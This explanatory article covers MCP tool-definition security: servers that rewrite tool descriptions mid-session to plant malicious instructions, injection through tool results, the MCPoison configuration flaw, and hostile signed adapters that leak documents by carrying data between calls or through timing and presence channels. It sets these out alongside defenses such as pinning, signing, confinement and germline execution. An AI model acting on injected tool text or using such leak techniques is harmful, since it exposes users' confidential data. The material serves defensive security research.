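The July 2026 version of MCP has detailed rules for keeping a list of tools up to date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires a server to state how long a client may reuse the list, for example five minutes (300,000 milliseconds). After that, the client should request the list again the next time it needs it. If the list changes sooner, the server can notify any client that has opened a channel for such notices. The notice does not include the new definitions or the names of the affected tools, but the client should then treat its stored copy as out of date.

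Suppose a client fetches a tool list from a server like productivity-suite at 9:00, with a five-minute limit, and the agent makes its third call at 9:03. If the server sends no notice, the agent normally keeps the harmless descriptions until at least 9:05. If it sends one at 9:03, a client that follows the rules discards the harmless list at once and gets the malicious one when it next needs the tools. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's official Python library automatically removes the stored list when a notice arrives, however recent the list is.

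These rules keep the list current, but the specification does not require clients to compare a new definition with the old one or to ask the user for approval again. Its general principles require users' explicit consent to all data access and operations. A client maker could reasonably apply that to a changed tool, but the rules for tools don't make this explicit.

Under a new rule, the set of tools that a server offers must not depend on the connection or change as a side effect of other requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the part about connections among the major changes since November 2025. A server that rewrites its descriptions after three calls, as Deadbugz did, appears to break the rule, at least if "set" includes descriptions as well as names. An attacker will not obey it, but honest servers now have fewer reasons to change their tools in the middle of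 a task, so client makers can more safely treat such a change as suspicious.

### Pinning a tool definition

Tool-definition pinning means storing a digest of each definition when the user approves it and comparing that digest with every later listing. Fogel recommends this method, which Shen and colleagues proposed earlier in the year. It resembles package pinning, except that the client computes the digest from text it receives while the adapter is running.

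The client first has to put the definition into a standard form, because the same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order or with extra line breaks. *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a specification for signing tool definitions, does this with RFC 8785, a published standard that sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and writes numbers in a uniform way. The standard does not change the text within fields, so adding even an invisible character to a description would change the digest.

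For the event-creating tool of the calendar adapter, the standard form might be:

```
{"description":"Adds a meeting to the calendar.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"guests":{"type":"array"},"time":{"type":"string"},"title":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"create_event"}
```

The client computes a SHA-256 digest of this line and stores it with the server's address and the tool's name. The table shows the tool over four days, using made-up, shortened digests.

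| Day | What the adapter sends | Digest of create_event | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The definition above | 3fa8c120 | Asks the user, then stores the digest |
| Tuesday | The same fields in another order, with line breaks | 3fa8c120 | Allows the tool |
| Wednesday | A description with an added sentence about including private notes | 96be04d7 | Withholds the tool, shows the new sentence and asks again |
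| Thursday | The original definition, and a new tool that deletes events | 3fa8c120 | Allows create_event and asks about the new tool |

Without the standard form, the client would have raised a false alarm on Tuesday. On Wednesday, it has to withhold the new description from the model while it waits for the user's answer, because a warning could come too late if the model had already read the text.

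A separate digest for each tool works better than one for the whole list. Long lists arrive in several pages, and the specification does not guarantee that all the pages reflect the same moment. Servers may also show fewer tools to users with fewer permissions. Either could change a digest of the whole list even if no tool had changed.

The client also has to decide which fields to pin. The name, description and parameters are the obvious minimum, but a definition can also contain a display title, an output schema and notes on the tool's behavior. jkelly-dev1's *hardened-mcp-server* tested this on real MCP servers using the July 2026 version of the protocol. Pinning only what the approval dialog had shown the user caught one case out of eight. This is a personal learning project with a small set of tests, so the ratio means little. But the explanation, that attacks use fields people don't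 review, is convincing.

For example, the July version lets a server mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a web header, where network equipment such as a company's proxy can read it. The specification warns developers not to do this with sensitive values. If an update marked the meeting's title, the tool's description would stay the same, and most approval dialogs probably would too, but a digest that included the full parameter list would change.

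Pinning would have worked well against Deadbugz. The server showed its harmless descriptions first, so a client would have stored those and found a mismatch after the third call. Pinning would not have helped a user whose first listing already contained the malicious text. Pinning only the tools would also have missed the server's altered prompts, which need their own digests.

### When the text stays the same

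Comparing definitions cannot reveal a change in what the adapter does, such as the extra recipient in postmark-mcp. Detecting or limiting what such an adapter discloses requires runtime controls.

An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's results. When the calendar adapter lists tomorrow's events, the text it returns is passed to the model, and a client can't pin that text because it is supposed to change every day. The specification advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model, but a sentence addressed to the model can satisfy every rule about the result's structure. Trail of Bits offers a wrapper for existing servers that holds back suspect responses for the user to review.

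### When the text changes too often

Developers improve descriptions all the time, often because the model has been choosing the wrong tool. The standard form removes differences in layout, but correcting one spelling mistake in a description still produces a new digest. If a user had ten adapters and each changed one description a month, the user would get ten approval requests a month, nearly all for harmless changes. After six months, the user might well approve a malicious change without reading it.

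Some servers also change their lists as part of their design. A reply in a thread on Cursor's forum, *MCP*, gives three examples:

- A server starts with a single tool for finding others, and adds those only when the agent needs them.
- A server offers only a login tool at first, then adds the user's own tools.
- A server looks at the type of project and adds tools to suit it.

The first two patterns would produce new approval requests in ordinary use. The July specification seems to rule out the first, because a call changes the tool list as a side effect. The second can continue in another form, since a server may still vary its list according to the credentials sent with each request. Unexpected changes should become less common as clients and servers adopt the new version, although rewording of tool descriptions will continue.

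Users could judge each request faster if they saw only the words that changed, which in the Wednesday example is one sentence about private notes. An attacker could respond by rewriting the whole description and hiding the harmful sentence in the middle. A company can also have an administrator review each change once for all employees. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design document for software that intercepts MCP traffic, describes a planned list of allowed digests with this kind of approval. An administrator would have more time and knowledge than most users, but would still get tired of reviewing harmless changes.

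### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

*ETDI* (2025) proposed adding signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The provider uses a private key to sign the full definition, which includes the tool's parameters, output format, version number and required permissions. The client verifies the signature before using the tool and asks the user to approve each new version of the definition.

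The signature would help if an intruder took over the server but not the key. At Smithery, for example, someone with the stolen cloud credential could have rewritten the descriptions a hosted adapter sent. If the author kept the signing key elsewhere, the intruder could not have signed the new text, and the client would have rejected it. Plain pinning would also have caught the change for existing users, but a new user would have had no earlier digest to compare it with. A signature would have protected both, provided the new user knew which key to trust.

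Signing tool definitions would have done little against Deadbugz, because the server's author was presumably the attacker and could have signed the harmless and malicious definitions with the same key. The user's protection would then have depended on the client requesting approval for the new version, which requires it to remember the old one. If the attacker had kept the same version number, the client would have needed to compare the definitions themselves, which pinning does without a signature.

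*ETDI* also claims that its versioning rules make changes to the program behind a tool visible, because any such change would require a new definition version. This depends on the provider following the rule. An attacker could change the program without changing the definition, whose signature would remain valid.

The proposal supports its design with diagrams of how each attack would fail. These explain the mechanism, but whether re-approval works in practice depends on how many false alarms it would cause and how users would respond to them, which the diagrams don't show.

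MCP has not adopted such a scheme. A separate proposal to add digest pinning to the protocol, SEP-1766, was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar. The tool rules published in July do not require pinning.

### Which clients recheck definitions

There is little evidence about major clients in 2026, and most of it comes from users. None of it shows a client comparing new definitions with the approved ones. *CodeGuard exploring MCP client side security* describes a server that rewrites a tool's description after three normal uses, much as productivity-suite did, to test whether clients notice. The write-up's statement that "no client re-prompts for approval" is part of its introduction to the attack, not a result of the test.

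The thread on Cursor's forum is about a different problem. A user reported that both Cursor's command-line agent and Claude Code ignored notices of changed tools and kept the old list until the session restarted. The user wanted new tools to appear sooner and considered the delay a fault.

A client that never reloads its tool list during a session would not have received Deadbugz's altered descriptions while the user was working, but it would have accepted whatever the server sent when it reconnected. Because productivity-suite kept its counts in memory, whether the client then received the altered descriptions would have depended on whether the server was still running and recognized it. Making clients reload the list promptly, without also comparing the new descriptions with the old ones, would let an attacker's changes reach the model faster.

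Support for the July specification is also uneven. According to Daniel Vaughan's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses it only for servers where the user has enabled it. Other connections presumably still follow an older version, which lacks the new rule against lists that change as a side effect of calls.

Organizations can add the check outside the client, in a gateway between the agent and its adapters. The gateway can compare each list of tools that passes through it with the last approved one. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, includes detection of changed tool schemas. A gateway can protect everyone in a company even if their clients do not recheck the tools, but only for connections that go through it.

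### MCPoison: an approved name with a new command

Cursor had already dealt with a related flaw in 2025. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that the editor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name and did not check whether the command behind that name had changed. They called the flaw MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136).

Cursor can read its MCP settings from a project file, which teams often share through their code repository. Each entry gives a server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor prompted the user to approve each new entry, but versions 1.2.4 and earlier did not prompt again if someone edited the command.

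Suppose a member of the calendar team added an entry called "calendar" with a harmless command, and a colleague approved it. Anyone who could write to the repository could later replace the command with one that ran a different program. After the colleague downloaded the latest changes and opened the project, Cursor would run that program with the colleague's permissions. The settings would show the same server name, and Cursor would display no warning. The attacker could keep this access as long as the entry stayed in the file.

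The attacker needed permission to change the repository, or some other way to edit the file on the victim's computer. Exploiting the flaw therefore mostly required a malicious colleague, a stolen account or a careless merge. An unsolicited pull request like those in the Deadbugz campaign could have changed the file if a maintainer had accepted it.

Version 1.3, released in July 2025, fixed the flaw by requiring approval again whenever an approved entry changes. The check is easy because the whole entry is on the user's computer, and it should cause few false alarms because people rarely edit these entries.

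Cursor's fix checks only the entry. If the command fetches an adapter from npm without naming a version, the entry stays the same when the publisher releases a new version. For a remote server like productivity-suite, the entry holds little more than a name and a web address. Neither changed after the third call, so the new check would not have warned the user.

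## A 2026 experiment with signed adapters that leak data

A user can verify every signature and review every changed tool description, and still run hostile code if the rightful publisher signed it. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested what protection remains in that case. They built correctly signed adapters that did their advertised job but contained hidden code that leaked confidential documents. Limiting which servers an adapter could contact stopped many of the leaks, but not those sent to a server the adapter needed for its work. They also built a defense that limits which documents each running copy of an adapter can access.

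### A correctly signed document reader

The attacker in this experiment controls the whole release, including its code, dependencies, declared destinations and all later updates. This covers both a dishonest publisher and an honest one whose release contains a poisoned library or, as with XZ Utils, code from a malicious maintainer. The attacker knows how the defense works but does not control the operating system's kernel, the company's rules about its data, or the program that relays the adapters' requests.

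The agent host pins the publisher's public key, so it accepts only releases signed with the matching secret key. Signed metadata gives each release's version, length and SHA-256 digest, and the host checks the package against these before unpacking it. An attacker who had stolen a publishing token but not the signing key would fail this check. Because the host pins the key and not the version, it accepts a new release signed by the publisher with the same key as an ordinary update. A user who had pinned an earlier, clean version would have kept it, but pinning a version doesn't help if the first release was already hostile.

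The main example is an adapter that reads scanned documents and sends some of them to a text-recognition service at a made-up address, ocr.example. The company labels its documents by sensitivity, so a salary sheet has the label "hr" and an invoice has the label "finance". Its policy lets ocr.example receive finance documents but not HR documents. The agent is allowed to read both.

A host usually starts a local adapter once and keeps it running for the whole session, so the same process handles both documents. In the first attack, the adapter processes the salary sheet in one call, and the hidden code keeps a copy in memory. When the agent later sends the invoice for text recognition, the code adds the salary sheet to that request. The signature is valid, the destination is on the permitted list, and the agent gets the result it requested. Restarting the adapter after every call would stop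 this attack by clearing its memory.

Restarting would not help if both documents arrived in the same call. Suppose the agent asks the adapter to annotate the invoice and supplies the salary sheet as a reference. The adapter then needs both documents for the task, and the hidden code can copy the salary sheet into the request meant for the invoice.

Aun and colleagues wrote 52 hostile releases by hand and tested whether checks before installation would catch them. After they disguised the code, a source-code scan flagged only one release. A trial run of three calls with decoy data flagged 28, but it missed some releases that waited before acting, as the Deadbugz server did.

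### What a list of permitted destinations can stop

The usual protection against a misbehaving adapter is confinement, which limits what it can reach while it runs. Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine with a read-only file system, no host credentials, and network access only to approved addresses. Stacklok's ToolHive does much of this. According to Help Net Security, it runs each server in its own container with a minimal permission file, but controlling what each user may request takes further setup.

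*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to MCP. Each server gets a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and a separate program blocks access to everything else. One example is a maps adapter whose code quietly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. Confinement works well here because a maps adapter does not need to contact the attacker's address.

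They also generated manifests automatically from the servers' source code, and developers who reviewed them accepted 80.9 percent without changes. Automatic generation could make confinement practical for the many servers that have no manifest. But a manifest generated from hostile code might list the attacker's address as something the adapter needs, so somebody would still have to review it.

A list of allowed destinations would probably have kept the MemOS malware from sending stolen credentials to the attacker's server, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because that used Postmark's own service. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent an attack that stays within the policy. InfoQ (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a malicious file got an agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on a service that the list allowed.

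The document reader needs the rule "may contact ocr.example" to process invoices, but the rule does not limit which documents the reader may send there. A company could inspect each request for salary data, but hidden code can encode or encrypt the data first.

### The comparison with MCPGuard-Dynamic

MCPGuard-Dynamic is a confinement tool that Meta released as open source in May 2026. It limits which files an adapter can open, which programs it can start and which servers it can contact. Its strongest controls run inside the Linux kernel, and it can reapply its policy at every tool call.

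Aun and colleagues built the tool from Meta's public code and wrote strict policies for a session of six calls. In this session, the agent summarized HR and board documents, sent an invoice to the text-recognition service, and posted a summary of a press release on a public blog. They ran each adapter three times under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations.

| What the hidden code did | Leaks without kernel controls (3 configurations) | Leaks with kernel controls (4 configurations) |
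|---|---|---|
| Sent documents straight to an unlisted server | 3 of 3 trials in each | None |
| Kept earlier documents and added them to a permitted request | 3 of 3 trials in each | 3 of 3 trials in each |
| Added other files the adapter was allowed to read | 3 of 3 trials in each | 3 of 3 trials in each |
| Nothing (clean adapter) | None | None |

Reapplying the policy at every call made no difference to the second attack, because the process and its memory persisted between calls.

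Three trials per condition is a small number, but more would add little because the result was the same every time and these programs probably behave the same way on every run. A more important limitation is that Aun and colleagues designed both the session and the attacks. They say in their abstract that MCPGuard failed to prevent the attack, which is true but a little unfair. As they explain later, the tool worked as designed and was not meant to control which document goes to which permitted server.

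They also ran the two strongest configurations and their own defense in the same test setup. The adapter that kept earlier documents leaked data in all three trials under MCPGuard and in none under the new defense. The comparison is fair only for this attack. Their version of the third attack in the table sent nothing in this setup even without protection, so its zero is not evidence that the defense works.

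In addition to handwritten attacks, the experiment used hostile versions of a note-reading adapter generated by a language model. The model produced 92 distinct programs in 189 attempts. The experiment kept the 91 that gave the same output as the clean adapter and leaked a protected note when no defense was in place. A destination list of the kind MCPGuard uses blocked all 71 programs that contacted an attacker's server, but none of the 20 that used a permitted server. The new defense blocked all 91.

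The destination list's overall figure of 78 percent depends on how many programs of each type the researchers chose to generate. The group sizes also suggest that the 20 programs came from a single family, written to one instruction, so they may be less varied than their number implies. The list's result follows almost directly from what such a list does. The test confirms that result but doesn't show how often real adapters behave this way.

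*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analyzed the code of 10,655 real MCP servers and found that privacy leaks were widespread. Its examples include exposed access tokens and plain-text passwords, which careless programming can cause as easily as malice.

### A clean process and disposable copies

The proposed defense, called germline execution, lets code run but controls what data the code can see, instead of trying to recognize hostile code. The name comes from a theory of heredity which held that nothing an organism acquires in life passes into the cells that produce its offspring.

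For the call that annotates an invoice with a salary sheet as a reference, it works as follows:

1. At installation, the host verifies the signature and starts the adapter in a confined process with no network access. This clean process loads the code and prepares to work, but it never receives user data.
2. When the agent makes the call, the host reads the documents' labels, but not their contents, and works out what each recipient may see. The text-recognition service may see the invoice, and the agent may see both documents.
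3. A trusted program called the broker inspects the clean process for anything that could carry data between copies, such as shared memory. If it finds something, it refuses to run the adapter.
4. The broker makes a disposable copy of the clean process to serve ocr.example. This copy gets the contents of the invoice but only the name of the salary sheet.
5. The copy has no network connection, so it passes its request to the broker, which sends it to ocr.example and returns the reply. The broker then destroys the copy.
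6. The broker makes a second copy to prepare the agent's answer and gives it both documents. If this copy tries to contact ocr.example, the broker does not send the request. It compares the request with the one the first copy made. If they match, it hands over the recorded reply, and if they differ, it records the mismatch and returns a placeholder.
7. The broker passes the answer to the agent with a label covering everything the second copy saw, then destroys that copy too.

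The hidden code runs in both copies, but the first has no salary sheet to steal and the second cannot send one to ocr.example. The attack that relies on memory also fails, because the copy that handles the later invoice starts from the clean process and has never held the earlier document.

Legitimate adapters sometimes need to keep data between calls, such as a login session. The broker can store this data in separate slots for different clearance levels, so the copy that serves ocr.example cannot read anything saved by a copy cleared for HR documents. An adapter that keeps such data only in its own memory would lose it after every call, and its developers would have to change it to use the broker's slots.

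Before the adapter runs, the host decides which copies to make, based on the destinations the adapter has declared. Making a copy for ocr.example only when the adapter tried to contact that server would avoid unneeded copies, but it would leak information. Hidden code could read one digit of a secret and contact the server only if the digit was 1. Whether a request arrived would then reveal the digit, even if the request contained only the invoice. When Aun and colleagues tested this attack with a secret of 64 binary digits, the server recovered all 64 in 64 calls. The server received no information about the secret when the copies were fixed in advance.

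### The guarantee in simple notation

Let ℓ(x) be the set of labels on a document x, and let c(d) be the set of labels that a destination d may receive. A document may go to d only if all of its labels are in that set, which is written ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d). The documents in a call that pass this test are the destination's view:

V(d) = { x : ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d) }

In the example, ℓ(invoice) = {finance}, ℓ(salary sheet) = {hr} and c(ocr.example) = {finance}. The view of ocr.example therefore contains only the invoice. The guarantee says that everything the adapter sends to a destination depends on five inputs:

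Requests(d) = F(m, V(d), s, t, R)

Here, m is the public information about the call, such as the tool's name; V(d) is the contents of the documents in the view; s is the stored information for that clearance level; t is the clock and random seed that the broker supplies; and R is the replies the copy may receive. F is whatever the adapter's code does, however hostile.

The five inputs do not include the contents of the salary sheet. If someone changed every salary in the sheet and left the inputs alone, ocr.example would receive the same requests, so it could learn nothing about the salaries from them. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. If the code uses randomness that the broker does not control, the requests may vary, but the probability of each one still does not depend on the salary sheet.

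The proof follows the path of the data. Only one copy can reach ocr.example, that copy starts clean, and it receives nothing outside the five inputs. This is an advantage over a scanner, which has to recognize each new trick, because the argument holds for code that nobody has examined. It rests on these assumptions:

- A copy can communicate only through the broker, and copies run one at a time.
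- The clean process contains no user data.
- The kernel, the broker, the labels and the signature check are all correct.
- The tool's name, its arguments and the names of documents are not secret.
- A reply from a service may contain anything that service is allowed to know, and the broker handles it accordingly.

The assumption about names and arguments would be hard to meet for many ordinary adapters. The calendar adapter receives a meeting's title, time and guests as arguments, so the defense would treat them as public and give them to every copy. To protect a meeting titled "Planned layoffs", the host would have to pass the title as a labeled item instead. The tests avoided this problem because their arguments contained only file paths and settings, though even a file path can reveal something if it includes a name like planned-layoffs.pdf.

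### Leaks detected in 153 attack runs

The largest test used five adapters, for documents, databases, web access, code checking and email. Aun and colleagues prepared 51 attacks and ran each one three times under each of six kinds of protection, for 153 runs per kind. They put a random marker in every protected document and searched everything that reached the receiving servers for the markers and several encoded forms of them.

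| Protection | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with sensitivity labels on the adapter's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One disposable copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

The labels in the second row keep the agent from forwarding a sensitive reply to the wrong person. They made little difference because most of the hidden code sent data out directly. The first two rows differ by six runs in which the agent itself forwarded protected replies, so the adapters caused 108 leaks in both cases.

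The fifth row is an ablation, a test of the defense with one part removed. Its nine leaks show why a call may need several copies. A single copy that held every document could still mix them, even though it started clean.

The zero in the last row covers only markers that the test could decode, so the test would have missed an encrypted one. The proof, if its assumptions hold, rules out leaks in any encoding. The other percentages would change with a different mix of attacks. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Aun conceived the defense, designed the attacks, and built and ran the tests, while a coauthor cross-checked the designs of the generated attacks. People trying to defeat the defense might have found attacks that Aun did not consider.

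In a smaller test, a language model chose the tool calls for seven document tasks. The agent completed all seven under the new defense. None of the five hostile adapters leaked a marker, compared with three under confinement with labeled replies.

Germline execution often blocks a leak without revealing that the adapter is hostile. In the comparison with MCPGuard, it recorded no mismatch because no copy ever held both the earlier documents and the invoice. The broker can compare requests only when a call needs more than one copy, and 31 of the 33 calls in the ordinary test session needed just one. Germline execution recorded 12 mismatches across the 153 attack runs. A company could therefore run a replaced adapter for months without leaking the protected documents or learning of the replacement.

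After a mismatch, the broker can rerun the adapter offline with and without the forbidden document. If the request changes only when the document is present, this is strong evidence against the exact release the publisher signed. The test produced such evidence against three of the four adapters that caused mismatches.

### The cost of a call

Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. Aun and colleagues describe this as 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process for every call, the usual way to clear an adapter's memory. But the defense is slower than leaving an adapter running between calls, as most do today. Summarizing a document took about 48.5 milliseconds, and the defense accounted for 47 of them. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, only slightly less than the 103 for a new process.

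The median task took 2.04 seconds with the defense and between 1.81 and 1.97 seconds with the other protections. Few users would notice the difference, because the language model takes much longer than the adapter. Each additional adapter that the host kept ready used about 12 megabytes of memory.

The prototype runs adapters written in Python on Linux. It handled 780 calls to four official MCP servers without changes to their code, and the results matched those of the unprotected servers except for the current time. The server for Git, a version-control program, needed slightly looser file rules to start. Many adapters are written in JavaScript, and Aun and colleagues expect other languages to need a different way of copying the clean process. They have not yet tested the prototype under heavy traffic or with many calls at once.

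### Harmful commands, remote adapters and timing

The guarantee covers which data reaches a destination, but not which commands the adapter sends there. A hostile calendar adapter could still delete every event, because a delete command doesn't have to contain protected data. To prevent this, the host would need separate rules about actions, such as requiring approval for each deletion.

The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp would probably have passed too, because a policy based on servers would have allowed the whole message to go to Postmark. The defense would have helped only if the company had treated each email recipient as a separate destination and enforced that outside the adapter.

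Remote adapters get weaker protection because the host cannot copy a program that runs on another company's machines. The host can withhold documents that the remote service is not cleared to see, and treat every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data the service has been allowed to receive. Treating replies this way is safe but blocks legitimate work. In a test with an honest remote adapter, the rule blocked all three attempts to post a result publicly, while ordinary labeling blocked one.

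The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. Hidden code that cannot send a secret directly may still be able to signal it by varying how fast it runs. When copies ran side by side, one could pass information to another at 38 to 48 bits per second. Running them one at a time cut this to at most 0.61 bits per second, but at that rate a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about seven minutes.

Somebody also has to label the documents and decide what each service may receive. A bank or hospital may already classify its files this way, but most people who connect an adapter to their mailbox do not. If the company in the example had labeled the salary sheet "finance" by mistake, the defense would have let the adapter send it to ocr.example.

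No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment or published criticism of it yet. Aun and colleagues plan to release the prototype and test results with the conference version of their paper, and to share the hostile adapters only with researchers who ask for them.
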